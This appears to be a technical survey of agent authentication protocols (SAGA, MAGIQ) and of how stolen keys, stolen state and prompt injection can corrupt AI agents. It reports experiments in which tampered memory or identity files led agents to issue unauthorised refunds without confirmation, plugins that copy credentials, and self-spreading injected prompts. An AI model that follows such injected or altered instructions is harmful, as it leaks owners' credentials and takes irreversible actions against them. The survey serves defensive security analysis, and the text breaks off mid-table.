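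It is less clear which keys the thief needs. In the protocol description, the orchestrator receives the token in encrypted form and attaches it to each request. Taken literally, the description never requires the orchestrator to prove that it can decrypt the token, so the TLS key and the token would be enough without the access-control key. The measured running times include a decryption step, so the software may be stricter than the description.

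The theft of tokens from Drift, a chat agent that companies use on their websites to talk to customers, shows the damage an attacker can do with bearer tokens. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that, from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens to enter the Salesforce databases of companies that used Drift. The attacker exported large amounts of data and searched it for more credentials, including Amazon cloud keys and passwords. Google's analysts estimated that the thefts may have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft, which owns Drift, and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

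Salesforce treated the tokens as sufficient proof of permission, so the attacker didn't have to trick the chat agent or break into each customer's systems. Binding the tokens to keys might have stopped this, but only if the attacker couldn't steal the keys too. Salesloft later traced the theft to an intrusion into Drift's cloud systems, where keys stored in ordinary files could have been stolen along with the tokens. SAGA has a similar problem because the agent stores its private keys and tokens on the same device. Keeping the keys in a hardware module would make binding much more effective.

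### Keys without state

Besides copying a backup, a thief can get keys without state by breaking the cryptography. SAGA's Provider stores each agent's public keys for TLS, access control and one-time use, all built on Curve25519. A powerful enough quantum computer could calculate the secret keys from these public ones. The attacker wouldn't have to touch Alice's laptop, so its logs would show no sign of the theft.

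Forward secrecy protects past sessions from someone who steals a long-term key, but not from an attacker with a quantum computer, who could break a recorded X25519 exchange and recover the temporary secrets. In MAGIQ's experiments, the attacker would have to break ML-KEM as well. Against SAGA, the attacker could also forge the signatures of owners and of the Provider, which would give them far more power than corrupting individual agents.

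A thief who has only an agent's keys may soon learn its state too, without breaking into anything else, by questioning the agents it has dealt with. For example, a thief who has the orchestrator's keys but doesn't know what the orchestrator has arranged can open a new session with Alice's calendar agent and ask it to confirm the details of Thursday's meeting, then ask Bob's agent the same thing. Each honest agent holds its part of the conversation and has no obvious reason to refuse, because the question looks like a normal one from an agent it's supposed to help. The contact policy and message limits restrict this, but a few well-chosen questions may be enough.

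### State without keys

How much a thief learns from stolen state depends on what the agent keeps. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs continuously on its owner's computer or in the cloud. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of memory in such agents. Working memory holds intermediate steps, usually in a temporary database. Short-term memory holds recent conversations, often in a local database file. Long-term memory holds the owner's preferences and other lasting knowledge. Someone who copies the disk may miss the working memory but will probably get the other two.

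The state may also contain credentials. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and two related platforms, NemoClaw and SeClaw, with five language models. The 406 tasks included malicious add-ons, altered memory, credential leaks and prompt injections. For each task, the researchers started a fresh copy of the platform and planted uniquely marked credentials in its files. A program then searched nine kinds of output, including replies, outgoing messages, memory and logs, for the markers.

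They found credentials in several places where an owner might not look:

- Configuration files held database passwords and API keys in plain text, and the agent could display them in response to an ordinary request to review the settings.
- The platforms hid known types of credential on the screen but wrote them unmasked to a log file. If the owner later asked the agent to read the log, it could repeat them.
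- When a user asked the agent to save its findings after fixing a connection problem, it could copy the password into its long-term memory.

None of the three platforms had a credential vault. With a vault, the model receives only a placeholder, such as the name of a password, and the surrounding software inserts the real value when an authorised tool needs it. Niu and colleagues judge that this would address nine of their ten types of credential leak. The exception is leakage through logs, which can expose other sensitive details of a tool call.

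In the tasks on leaking credentials and other data, the attack success rate ranged from 4.8% with Claude Opus 4.6 on NemoClaw to 67.8% with GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw. These attacks worked by getting the agent to reveal its data, so the rates don't measure the risk from a thief who can already read the disk. A model that keeps passwords out of its replies offers no protection against that thief.

Most of these credentials are for outside services and don't prove the agent's identity to other agents, but they are often bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them. A thief with Alice's memory files but no SAGA keys may be unable to send Bob's agent a valid message, yet still be able to enter her company's database.

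A stolen system prompt and context show what the agent is working on, which instructions it follows and perhaps when it asks for approval. A thief can use this information to write a prompt injection that fits the task. A thief who also had the model's weights could try many versions in private before sending one to the real agent.

Weights alone usually reveal little about Alice. In SAGA's experiments, some agents ran on Qwen-2.5, a model anyone can download, and others ran on OpenAI models whose weights stayed on OpenAI's servers. Stealing the weights would be more serious if Alice's company had trained the model on private data, because a thief might be able to extract some of it.

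### Writing to the agent's state

A thief who can read an agent's state learns what the agent knows, and one who can also write to it may be able to change what the agent does. In February 2026 the security company Wiz reported that a misconfigured database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had let anyone read and change the site's data without logging in. The database contained about 1.5 million agents' API keys and 35,000 email addresses. Anyone who read an agent's key could post as that agent, and even without a key they could alter posts that other agents would read. Wiz's researchers found the problem and reported it, so the numbers measure what was exposed, not how much criminals took.

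Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, measured what changes to an agent's stored files can do. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with working connections to Gmail and the payment service Stripe, and created 12 scenarios involving leaks of private data or harmful actions that are hard to reverse, such as refunds and deletions. In each scenario they compared the unaltered agent with versions in which they had tampered with one part of its state:

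- its knowledge, meaning the facts and habits recorded in its memory file;
- its identity, meaning the files that describe its character, its owner and its rules;
- its capabilities, meaning the skills it has installed, which can include programs.

The attack had two phases. In the first, a message caused the agent to save false information, or the researchers installed a malicious skill. In the second, usually in a new session, another request triggered the harmful action. For example, a false memory could make an unauthorised refund seem routine. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation, and they checked the result outside the agent, such as by looking for the refund in Stripe. They tested each of the four models on 88 cases and averaged the results over five runs.

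Without tampering, the harmful requests succeeded in 10.0% to 36.7% of cases, depending on the model, with an average of 24.6%. The full two-phase attack raised that average to 74.4% for knowledge, 64.3% for identity and 68.3% for capabilities.

A thief who can edit the files directly doesn't have to persuade the agent to save anything. Wang and colleagues also measured the second phase with the altered state already in place, which is closer to this kind of theft.

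| Model | No tampering | Altered knowledge | Altered identity | Altered capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 93.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 88.3% | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 84.2% | 76.2% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

The columns average about 80% for knowledge, 80% for identity and 68% for capabilities. The difference from the full attack is largest for identity, because models sometimes refused to rewrite their own rules but usually followed the rewritten ones. Opus 4.6 was the most resistant but still carried out most of the harmful actions once the false information was in its files.

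Niu and colleagues got a much lower figure for Opus 4.6 on the same platform, OpenClaw. Across their 60 tasks on altered memory and settings, attacks succeeded in 10% of cases with Opus, although the rate reached 80% with GPT-5.1-Codex on NemoClaw. Many of the tasks involved getting the agent to display unmasked passwords, which Opus may be particularly good at avoiding, and some depended on the agent saving the false instruction itself. *Your Agent, Their Asset*, by contrast, used attacks written by hand to fit the agent's normal work. The two results probably reflect the kinds of harm tested more than a single rate at which Opus follows false memories. Newer models may behave differently from those in either study.

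Defences that rely on the agent's judgement are of limited use against a thief with direct access. Wang and colleagues told the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its knowledge or identity files. This cut the success rate of malicious changes from 87.0% to 5.0% on average, but no model accepted more than 13.2% of legitimate updates. The instruction also applies only to the agent, so it doesn't stop another program from editing the same files. A check that detects unauthorised edits would be more relevant, but in tests by Niu and colleagues, SeClaw's partial version reduced the success rate of memory attacks by only about one percentage point.

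Write access can also let a thief steal everything else. Niu and colleagues tested malicious plugins, programs that the platform loads when it starts. These attacks succeeded every time with every model on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, because the plugin copied the credentials before the model received any text. They always failed on SeClaw, because it doesn't load plugins that come with skills. A thief who can't read Alice's keys but can add a plugin to her agent may still get the agent's own software to read them, unless they are in a hardware module.

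### When a thief takes both

Ordinary malware can take keys and state together. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials, reported that an infostealer (a program that collects passwords and files) had copied a victim's OpenClaw folder. The stolen files included an access token for the agent's gateway, the private key that identified the device, the file describing the agent's character, and its memory files.

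If the gateway was reachable over the internet, the thief might be able to use the token and the private key to connect to the victim's agent or pose as the device. The memory files could supply the background to make the impersonation convincing. The report covers a single victim and doesn't establish that anyone used the files. According to Hudson Rock, the malware had no special module for OpenClaw and found the folder through a general search for sensitive files.

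## Corruption before the protocol starts and corruption during it

An infostealer can copy an agent's files at any time, including halfway through a task. MAGIQ's attacker model excludes theft during a task by assuming static (non-adaptive) corruption, in which the adversary chooses every victim before the protocol starts. An adaptive adversary picks its victims while the protocol runs and can base each choice on what it has already seen. Its set of victims can only grow under the definition in *Multi-party Quantum Computation* (Smith, 2001), because a corrupted party can't become honest again.

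A mobile adversary moves from victim to victim. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) introduced this model by analogy with the spread of a virus or worm. In every round, the adversary infects machines at a certain rate, and the defenders detect infected machines at the same rate. Only a fixed fraction of the machines can be infected in any one round, but over time the infection may reach all of them. Ostrovsky and Yung showed how to keep a computation reliable under these conditions with a polynomial amount of extra work.

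Suppose someone hacks Bob's email agent on Wednesday, and Bob reinstalls it with new keys on Friday. In the static model, the agent must count as corrupted for the whole week or not at all. In the adaptive model, it can count as honest on Monday and Tuesday and corrupted from Wednesday on, and in the mobile model it can also count as honest again after Friday's reinstall.

### A committee of five

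An example shows the difference between static and adaptive security. Carol wants to protect the password to a payment account, so she splits it among 5 of her company's 100 agents, chosen at random, and announces their names. Four of them receive random numbers, and the fifth receives the password, written as a number, minus the sum of the other four. Adding all five shares gives the password. Any four reveal nothing about it, because the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like a clock. The adversary may corrupt up to 10 agents but can't corrupt Carol.

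A static adversary must choose its ten victims before the draw. Of the 75,287,520 possible committees of five, 252 consist entirely of its victims, so its chance of getting the password is about 3 in a million. An adaptive adversary waits for Carol's announcement, corrupts the five members and gets the password every time, using only five of its ten corruptions.

Scaling up the system helps only against the static adversary. With 1,000 agents, a committee of 10 and 100 corruptions, the static adversary's chance of winning falls to about 7 in 100 billion, but the adaptive adversary still always wins.

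The example is a small version of one in the 1996 paper by Canetti and colleagues, where the adversary may corrupt t parties and the committee has √t members. The scheme satisfies the static definition even though it is obviously weak, since the committee is public and smaller than the number of agents the adversary can take over. The same weakness could appear wherever an orchestrator publicly picks a few agents to review a payment or approve a change.

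A mobile adversary could succeed while controlling only one agent at a time, by corrupting the five members in turn and copying each one's share. To prevent this, the members would have to replace their shares regularly, so that old shares can't be combined with new ones.

### Why adaptive security is hard to prove

Many security proofs rely on a simulator, a program that imitates a run of the protocol without knowing the honest parties' secrets. If the adversary can't tell the imitation from a real run, the real messages can't have revealed those secrets.

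Against a static adversary, the simulator knows from the start which agents are corrupted. When two honest agents exchange encrypted messages, the simulator can encrypt zeros instead of the real contents, because the adversary will never see the keys. This stops working if the adversary can corrupt one of the two agents later. Suppose the simulator has encrypted a 0 as a message from Alice's calendar agent to Bob's email agent. The adversary then corrupts Bob's agent, and the simulator learns that the message should have been a 1. It has to produce keys and random bits that make the old ciphertext look like an encryption of 1, but in a standard encryption scheme no ciphertext can be a valid encryption of both 0 and 1.

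Canetti and colleagues described this obstacle in 1996 and discussed two ways around it. Feldman, and independently Beaver and Haber, had proposed that every party erase the data it used for encryption and decryption, for instance at the end of each round. If a party really has erased the data, an adversary that corrupts it later has nothing to compare with the old ciphertexts.

Their own solution, non-committing encryption, doesn't require erasure. It lets the simulator create special ciphertexts that it can later open as either 0 or 1. The one-time pad, which adds a random key bit to each message bit, shows how this is possible. A ciphertext bit of 1 could be a 0 encrypted with the key bit 1, or a 1 encrypted with the key bit 0, so the simulator can choose the key after it learns the message. However, the pad needs as many key bits as message bits.

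Canetti and colleagues built versions based on RSA or Diffie–Hellman that don't need a shared pad. Ciphertexts with two possible openings almost never occur in normal use, so the receiver can still decrypt reliably. They used these versions to prove that parties can compute any function securely against an adaptive adversary that corrupts fewer than a third of them, even if nobody erases anything. They add that standard techniques raise the limit to just under half.

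TLS doesn't normally have this flexibility. A given ciphertext has at most 2²⁵⁶ decryptions under a 256-bit key, while a 1,000-byte message has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. So for almost every real conversation, no key would decrypt the simulator's ciphertext to that conversation, unless the proof treats the cipher as an idealised random function. MAGIQ's proof doesn't face this problem directly because it assumes an ideal secure channel in place of TLS. The problem would probably return in a proof that real TLS matches the ideal channel under adaptive corruption, but this is an inference that Avizheh and colleagues don't discuss.

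With ordinary encryption, the protocol may be safe in practice even though the simulation used in the usual proof fails. In the committee example, however, there is an actual attack, and the adversary gets the password.

### When static security is enough

*On adaptive vs. non-adaptive security of multiparty protocols* (Canetti, Damgaard and colleagues, 2001) examines when a protocol with static security also has adaptive security. The answer depends on the definition of security, on whether corrupted parties may deviate from the protocol, and sometimes on the number of parties. The paper compares Canetti's 2000 definition with one by Dodis, Micali and Rogaway.

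| Definition | Adversary | Is adaptive security stronger than static? |
|---|---|---|
| Canetti | Active, at least three parties | Yes |
| Canetti | Passive, few parties | No, apart from a technical condition on corruption after the protocol ends |
| Canetti | Passive, many parties | Yes, except when the imitation must be perfect and computing power is unlimited |
| Dodis, Micali and Rogaway | Passive or active, any number | No |

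The active case matters most for MAGIQ because its corrupted agents may send anything. Canetti and colleagues prove the separation with a simple, seemingly harmless protocol. In terms of the running example, Carol's orchestrator sends one bit to Alice's agent and then another to Bob's, where 1 means "approved" and 0 means "refused". The adversary may corrupt the orchestrator and Alice's agent but not Bob's.

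A static adversary gains no improper advantage. If it controls the orchestrator from the start, it can choose both bits, but no protocol can stop a corrupted party from lying about its own input. If it controls only Alice's agent, it can read the first bit but can't change the second.

An adaptive adversary first corrupts Alice's agent and reads the first bit. If the bit is 0, it stops. If the bit is 1, it corrupts the orchestrator before the second message goes out and sends Bob a 0. With a trusted intermediary, the orchestrator would hand over both bits before anyone received either, so the adversary would have to decide whether to corrupt it without knowing the first bit. A simulator therefore cannot reproduce an attack that corrupts the orchestrator only when the first bit is 1.

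Canetti and colleagues trace the problem to the protocol revealing information before the parties have committed to their inputs. The definition by Dodis, Micali and Rogaway prevents this by requiring every input to be settled in a fixed round, before the adversary learns any output. It also places no limit on the simulator's computing power. Under these two conditions, static and adaptive security are equivalent.

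AI agents are unlikely to benefit from this equivalence. The orchestrator reads Alice's free hours before it writes to Bob's agent, so its later messages depend on earlier replies, and no single round determines them all. MAGIQ's guarantees also assume an adversary with limited computing power.

The passive case shows why the number of parties can matter. A passive adversary gains nothing by corrupting anyone early, so it can wait until the protocol ends and then read the parties' records one at a time. Canetti and colleagues compare this to turning over cards, where the adversary chooses each card based partly on the ones it has already seen. The simulator starts with blank cards and must fill in each one convincingly when the adversary turns it over.

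Because the protocol has static security, the simulator can already produce convincing internal states for any fixed set of corrupted parties. But if it generated states only once at each step, they might be ones that would never have led the real adversary to corrupt that set. It therefore keeps generating states until it finds some that would have led the adversary to corrupt exactly the parties corrupted so far. When the static simulation is perfect, the expected time grows in proportion to the number of sets the adversary could corrupt. With n parties there can be 2ⁿ such sets, so the method is efficient only when n is small.

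### Guessing the victims in advance

A more direct way to try to get adaptive security from static security is to guess which parties the adversary will corrupt, and the number 2ⁿ appears there too. The following derivation is analysis, not a result from the papers above.

Suppose an adaptive adversary can forge a message from an honest agent with probability p. We can build a static adversary that runs it as a subroutine. The static adversary picks one of the 2ⁿ sets of the n agents at random and corrupts that set at the start, but lets those agents behave honestly. When the adaptive adversary asks to corrupt an agent in the set, the static adversary hands over that agent's keys and state. If the adaptive adversary's choices don't match the set, the static adversary gives up.

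Until a request arrives, every agent behaves honestly, so the adaptive adversary's choices can't depend on the guess. The guess is therefore right with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the static adversary succeeds with probability p/2ⁿ. If every static adversary succeeds with probability at most ε, then p ≤ 2ⁿε.

The factor is 4 for two agents and 1,048,576 for twenty. If ε is 2⁻¹²⁸, the bound for twenty agents is 2⁻¹⁰⁸, still tiny. For 100 agents it is 2⁻²⁸, or about 1 in 268 million, and from 128 agents upwards it is at least 1, which is true of any probability and so gives no guarantee. In the committee example, the adversary can choose ten victims in about 17 trillion ways. Multiplying the static adversary's 3 in a million chance of success by 17 trillion gives a number far above 1, so the bound doesn't contradict the adaptive adversary's certain success.

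The factor falls from 2ⁿ to n if the adversary's goal is to forge a message from a single honest agent and the static model lets it corrupt all the others, because it then only has to guess which agent the forgery will target. For a thousand agents, the factor is 1,000.

The argument works for definitions in which the adversary tries to produce a specific result that others can check, such as a forged signature. With some care, it also works when the adversary has to tell two cases apart, for example by working out which of two messages an agent encrypted. A wrong guess lowers the measured success rate but doesn't invalidate the argument.

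This guessing argument doesn't work in general for simulation-based definitions, because the simulation has to be convincing in almost every run, and a guess may be right in only one run in 2ⁿ. In the orchestrator example, which has three parties, guessing would multiply the error by at most 8. The static simulation has zero error, so the argument would give zero error against an adaptive adversary too, but such an adversary breaks the protocol completely.

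This matters for MAGIQ because its theorem uses Canetti's 2001 framework, which is based on a simulator. An ordinary MAGIQ session has only two agents, so multiplying by 4 might be a reasonable way to claim adaptive security for a single property such as unforgeability, but it doesn't extend the whole theorem to adaptive security.

### Whether static corruption suits AI agents

The main reason to assume static corruption is that it makes proofs manageable. Smith chose it because it considerably simplified his definitions and proofs, though he believed his protocols were also adaptively secure. The assumption is still common. *A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) calls static security the standard notion for threshold signatures, which a group of parties can produce only when enough of them cooperate.

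Ramanan and colleagues also assume static corruption in zk-DEAP. Their adversary picks its victims after seeing the public parameters but before the participants generate their keys. They suggest that recent work on FROST, a threshold Schnorr scheme, might extend their analysis to adaptive corruption. The attack Crites and Stewart describe is a reason for caution, but it may not apply because zk-DEAP uses FROST to generate keys, not to sign.

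Static corruption also accurately describes some AI agents, such as those an attacker registers. MAGIQ assumes that owners are honest, so the closest case in its model is an agent whose software already contains malicious code when its owner registers it.

The assumption may also be a fair approximation when sessions are short. In experiments by Avizheh and colleagues, two GPT-5.4 agents took about 14 to 32 seconds to finish a calendar, email or writing task. A thief who breaks into Alice's laptop at a random moment is unlikely to do so during those seconds. The chance rises with longer sessions, and Avizheh and colleagues also calculated costs for sessions of up to a day.

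Prompt injection undermines this argument because its timing isn't random. Agents read hostile text while they work, so the attack tends to arrive during a task, and it can lead to corruption if the agent then reveals its keys.

An injection can also influence which agents are affected next. Avizheh and colleagues cite work by Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) on control-flow hijacking, in which an injected orchestrator sends parts of its task to malicious agents. They also cite *Kill-Chain Canaries* (2026), which follows marked text through four stages: an agent encounters it, stores it, passes it on and acts on it.

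The third stage, passing the text on, makes self-spreading prompts possible. These tell an agent to do something harmful and to include the same prompt in its outgoing messages. For example, a malicious meeting invitation might infect Alice's calendar agent, which passes the text to Carol's orchestrator along with Alice's free hours. The orchestrator passes the text to Bob's email agent, which sends it to everyone on the guest list. Nobody has to plan this route, because it depends on which agents talk to each other during the task.

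Avizheh and colleagues cite studies of such attacks, including *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). According to its full title, a single image can jailbreak a million agents exponentially fast, which means getting their models to ignore their safety rules. If every infected agent infects one new agent per round, a single infection reaches more than a million agents in 20 rounds. Real outbreaks would probably be slower, since some models would ignore the prompt and many agents would keep contacting the same few partners.

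It would be unsound to fit such an outbreak into the static model by treating every agent that eventually becomes infected as corrupted from the start. The static theorem covers only sets of victims that don't depend on what happens during the run, and the committee example shows how much can go wrong when they do. This approach would also give up all protection for those agents while they were still honest.

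The mobile model fits self-spreading prompts better in one respect, since an agent may recover when its owner clears the malicious text from its context and memory. But Ostrovsky and Yung assume that detection keeps pace with infection, which may not hold for agents. Suppose that in each round every infected agent infects one more, and then the defenders clean 10 agents. An outbreak of 10 stays at 10, but an outbreak of 11 grows to 42 in five rounds.

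Static corruption therefore seems adequate for modeling agents that are malicious from registration and occasional thefts between short sessions. It poorly describes attacks that reach agents through their messages, and these attacks are probably the more common danger for agents that read text from strangers.

### MAGIQ's guarantees after a theft during a session

The proof of MAGIQ has four parts, which cover registration, permission to contact another agent, sessions between two agents, and tasks that an orchestrator divides among several agents. Avizheh and colleagues state all four only for static adversaries, so all five of MAGIQ's security goals formally depend on the assumption that the adversary is static. Some of the goals would probably hold without it, but the assessment below is an analysis of the protocol, not a result that Avizheh and colleagues have proved.

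Registration and contact permissions are the safest. Registration is carried out by the owner and the Provider, neither of whom the adversary can corrupt. The Provider checks the contact policy the same way no matter when the theft happens. If Alice allows ten sessions with Bob's email agent and the two agents have used four, someone who steals her agent's keys can get at most the remaining six.

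An adversary should also be unable to forge signatures from an agent that is still honest, because guessing which of the n agents it will target weakens the bound in the security proof by only a factor of n. Attribution becomes less clear once the adversary has corrupted the agent. In the static model, an agent is either honest or corrupted throughout, so the time of signing doesn't matter. It matters if the agent can be corrupted partway through, because a thief who steals its key on Wednesday can backdate a message to Tuesday, when the agent was still honest.

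The message limit probably still holds as long as the other agent in the session stays honest, because that agent keeps its own count. The time limit may loosen. When both agents are honest, the shorter of their two time limits applies, but when one is corrupted, MAGIQ guarantees only the honest agent's limit. If Alice allows ten minutes and Carol allows an hour, corrupting Alice's agent in the fifth minute could extend the session to an hour.

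Confidentiality depends most on when the corruption happens. Messages between two agents that both stay honest are probably safe. If an agent is corrupted later, the secrecy of its earlier messages depends on forward secrecy, which the static theorem doesn't cover, and on what the agent has kept in its notes.

Avizheh and colleagues guarantee the message and time limits only if at least one of the two agents in a session is honest. A self-spreading prompt could break this condition. If the first agent's messages corrupt the second, both agents can be corrupt by the end of a session that began with both honest.

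## How access tokens and message budgets limit a corrupted agent

SAGA and MAGIQ both limit a corrupted agent by having the agent at the other end refuse its messages. In SAGA, the receiving agent counts requests against an access token it issued. In MAGIQ, each agent counts the other's messages against a message budget signed by the other's owner.

### How an agent gets an access token in SAGA

Suppose Alice has to move Thursday's meeting, so her calendar agent contacts Carol's orchestrator. Carol controls such contact through the orchestrator's contact policy. Its rules match agents' names and give each matching agent a number of one-time keys. Syros and colleagues give this example, in which an asterisk stands for any text:

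| Agents that may make contact | One-time keys |
|---|---|
| alice@company.com:calendar_agent | 15 |
| *@company.com:calendar_agent | 10 |
| *@company.com:* | 25 |
| bob@mail.com:* | 100 |

The calendar agent matches the first three rules. The most specific rule applies, so the agent can get 15 keys, even though the general rule for the company would give it 25.

Carol generates the one-time keys in advance. The orchestrator keeps the secret halves, while Carol signs the public halves and uploads them to the Provider. The calendar agent then gets a token as follows:

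1. It asks the Provider for permission to contact the orchestrator. The Provider finds the rule that applies and, on first contact, sets a counter for this pair of agents to 15.
2. The Provider hands over one public one-time key and lowers the counter to 14. It never gives out several keys at once, which limits what a thief might find on Alice's laptop.
3. The calendar agent opens a TLS connection to the orchestrator and presents the key.
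4. Both agents use the Diffie–Hellman exchange to compute a shared key from the calendar agent's access-control key and the one-time key.
5. The orchestrator writes a token with an expiry time, a request limit and the calendar agent's public access-control key. It encrypts the token under the shared key and sends it.
6. The calendar agent attaches the token to every request. Each time, the orchestrator checks that it issued the token to this agent, that the token hasn't expired and that some requests remain.

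The Provider takes no part in the last step. If the TLS connection drops, the agents can open a new one and keep using the same token.

A request for a one-time key fails if the counter has reached zero or the orchestrator's stock of keys has run out. A thief might exhaust this shared stock to block other agents, although Syros and colleagues don't discuss this. Suppose Carol has uploaded 100 keys. Under the fourth rule, someone who steals one of Bob's agents could request all 100 without using any, leaving none for Alice's agent until Carol generates more.

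### How many requests a thief can send

The limits in SAGA imply a bound on what a thief can do to one contact. The formula below is analysis, not a result that Syros and colleagues state. Let *r* be the number of requests left on the current token, *k* the number of one-time keys the thief can still get, and *Q* the number of requests that each token allows. The thief can send at most

r + kQ

requests. If the theft happens before the calendar agent has contacted the orchestrator, r is 0 and k is 15. With 10 requests per token, the bound is 15 × 10 = 150. If the agent has already used three tokens and sent six requests on a fourth, the thief can send the remaining 4 requests and obtain 11 more tokens, which gives 4 + 110 = 114.

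This bound depends on the orchestrator being honest and on Carol not adding keys. The orchestrator must also accept each one-time key only once. The published steps have it check that a key is valid, but they don't include deleting the secret half after use. If the orchestrator accepted a key more than once, a thief could use it to obtain several tokens.

These limits also depend on the Provider being honest. Laws and colleagues describe how a compromised Provider could hand out extra one-time keys or falsify its access checks. It could ignore the limit of 15 keys, but it couldn't invent usable ones, because the orchestrator must hold the matching secret halves. If Carol had uploaded 100 keys, the bound would rise from 150 requests to 1,000.

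An honest calendar agent may also send 150 requests, so the limit still lets the thief send as many as Carol would have allowed Alice. Dividing the same total into smaller tokens doesn't change this, but the thief has to return to the Provider more often, and the Provider can refuse the next key if Carol has blocked the agent by then.

The bound also applies to each contact separately, so if 20 agents accept the calendar agent on the same terms, the thief can send 3,000 requests in total.

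A single request can do a lot of harm. In one SAGA experiment, an agent asked another for its owner's expenses from a conference trip. One reply gave the hotel bill, two restaurant meals, the registration fee and the owner's email address. Syros and colleagues argue that limiting the number of interactions also protects against malicious prompts that spread between agents. The limit could reduce repeated attempts, but one message may be enough to pass on such a prompt.

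SAGA's limits restrict only the agent that opens contact. If the thief has corrupted the orchestrator instead, the thief issues the tokens and can set any request limit in them. The honest calendar agent then has to decide for itself when to stop sending information.

### Eight attacks on SAGA

Syros and colleagues implemented eight attacks, which they label A1 to A8.

| Attack | What the attacker tries | Where SAGA stops it |
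|---|---|---|
| A1 | Connecting without valid TLS credentials | The TLS handshake |
| A2 | Connecting without a one-time key or a token | The receiving agent's check before it issues a token |
| A3 | Using an expired or used-up token | The receiving agent's token check |
| A4 | Presenting another agent's registration, signed by the Provider | The receiving agent's signature check |
| A5 | Using a token issued to another agent | The receiving agent's token check |
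| A6 | Contacting an agent whose policy excludes the attacker | The Provider, which refuses a one-time key |
| A7 | Registering copies of itself or other new agents | The check that a human is registering |
| A8 | Using a valid token | Nowhere, until the token expires or runs out |

In A1 to A6, the attacker lacks a credential or permission that the receiving agent or the Provider requires. A8 is the relevant test for an attacker who has stolen the calendar agent's keys and state during a conversation with the orchestrator. This attacker has everything needed for that contact: a valid certificate, a current token, the access-control key named in the token and permission under the contact policy.

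If an attacker has stolen an agent's keys and internal state, the orchestrator can only count the attacker's requests. SAGA therefore limits how many requests the attacker can make and for how long. The other seven checks protect against attackers who have stolen less or nothing.

The experiment shows that the software performs these checks, but it doesn't rule out untested attacks, such as using stolen one-time keys to bypass the contact policy.

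### MAGIQ's hash chains

In MAGIQ, owners can also limit what their own agents send. The contact policy limits both outgoing and incoming sessions, and the Provider applies the lower limit. If Alice lets her calendar agent open ten sessions with the orchestrator but Carol accepts only four, the Provider permits four. Each permission contains a random number that the receiving agent stores, so nobody can use it twice.

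Within a session, MAGIQ counts messages with a hash chain. Avizheh and colleagues take the idea from Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir's 1996 scheme for very small payments. In that scheme, a customer spends one value of the chain at a time.

A chain for three messages shows how it works. In place of a real hash function, take a simple rule: square the number, divide by 77 and keep the remainder. Starting from the seed 5, the calendar agent gets

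5 → 25 → 9 → 4.

Alice's signing software signs the end value, 4, together with the length, 3. The agent then reveals the other values in reverse order:

- With its first message, it reveals 9. The orchestrator computes 9² = 81, which leaves a remainder of 4, the value Alice signed.
- With its second message, it reveals 25. The orchestrator computes 25² = 625, which leaves 9.
- With its third message, it reveals 5. The orchestrator computes 5² = 25, and the chain is used up.

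This toy rule is insecure because anyone can work backwards from 4 to 9, which is infeasible with SHA-256. A corrupted agent can build a chain of any length, but the orchestrator won't accept it without Alice's signature on the chain's end value and length. MAGIQ counts the message that opens the session toward the budget, so a budget of three leaves two more messages.

A real link also includes other information. If ρⱼ is the value at position j, then

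ρⱼ = H(ρⱼ₋₁, j, session identifier, name of the other agent).

The other agent's name stops a thief from using one signed chain with several agents. Without it, the thief could use a chain for ten messages with 20 agents, for a total of 200 messages. The session identifier stops the thief from reusing the chain in a later session with the same agent. The position j lets the orchestrator check which value it has received and detect where an agent cheats.

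The receiving agent has its own chain, signed by its owner. Unlike SAGA, MAGIQ therefore limits a corrupted receiving agent's replies as well as a corrupted initiator's requests.

### Sharing a budget among several agents

An orchestrator often needs to divide one message budget among several agents. Suppose Carol allows 40 messages for arranging the budget review, and the orchestrator plans to contact four agents. It makes four chains of ten, each with a different agent's name in its links. If it used a single chain of 40, each agent would need to know which values the orchestrator had already used with the others.

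Carol's software could sign all four end values separately, but MAGIQ saves signatures by using a Merkle tree, which combines many values into one hash. Call the end values e₁ to e₄. The software computes the hash of each, h₁ to h₄, and combines them in pairs:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄).

It then signs only the root and the chain length. To show Alice's agent that e₁ belongs to the tree, the orchestrator sends e₁, h₂ and h₃₄. Alice's agent can compute the root from these and compare it with the one Carol signed. The proof stays short as the tree grows. For a tree of 1,024 chains, the orchestrator sends only ten hashes along with e₁.

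An adversary who corrupts the orchestrator after Carol has signed can't transfer Bob's unused messages to Alice's agent, because each honest agent still accepts only the messages on its own chain. The same restriction applies to an honest orchestrator that finds it needs 12 messages for Alice and only three for Bob. The orchestrator can assign two chains to one agent, but it has to plan this in advance.

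For tasks that the orchestrator can't plan in advance, Carol also signs a Merkle tree, this time of the public keys for a batch of single-use signing keys. The orchestrator uses one key to sign each new chain. Five keys and chains of ten messages give a limit of 50 messages, but this limit seems to fail when the orchestrator is corrupted.

Avizheh and colleagues assume that the orchestrator keeps track of its keys and never uses one twice. A thief could ignore this rule and use the same key to sign one chain for Alice's agent and another for Bob's. Both agents would find a valid signature and a valid Merkle proof, and neither would know about the other's chain. If the Provider allowed one session with each of 20 agents, the thief could send 200 messages instead of 50. This attack is an inference from the published steps. It doesn't work against the planned version, because each chain already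 contains an agent's name when Carol signs the tree.

### Which owner's limits apply

Suppose Alice allows her agent ten messages and ten minutes in a session with the orchestrator, while Carol allows 20 messages and an hour. The rules that Avizheh and colleagues give lead to these limits:

| Corrupted agent | Message limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 minutes |
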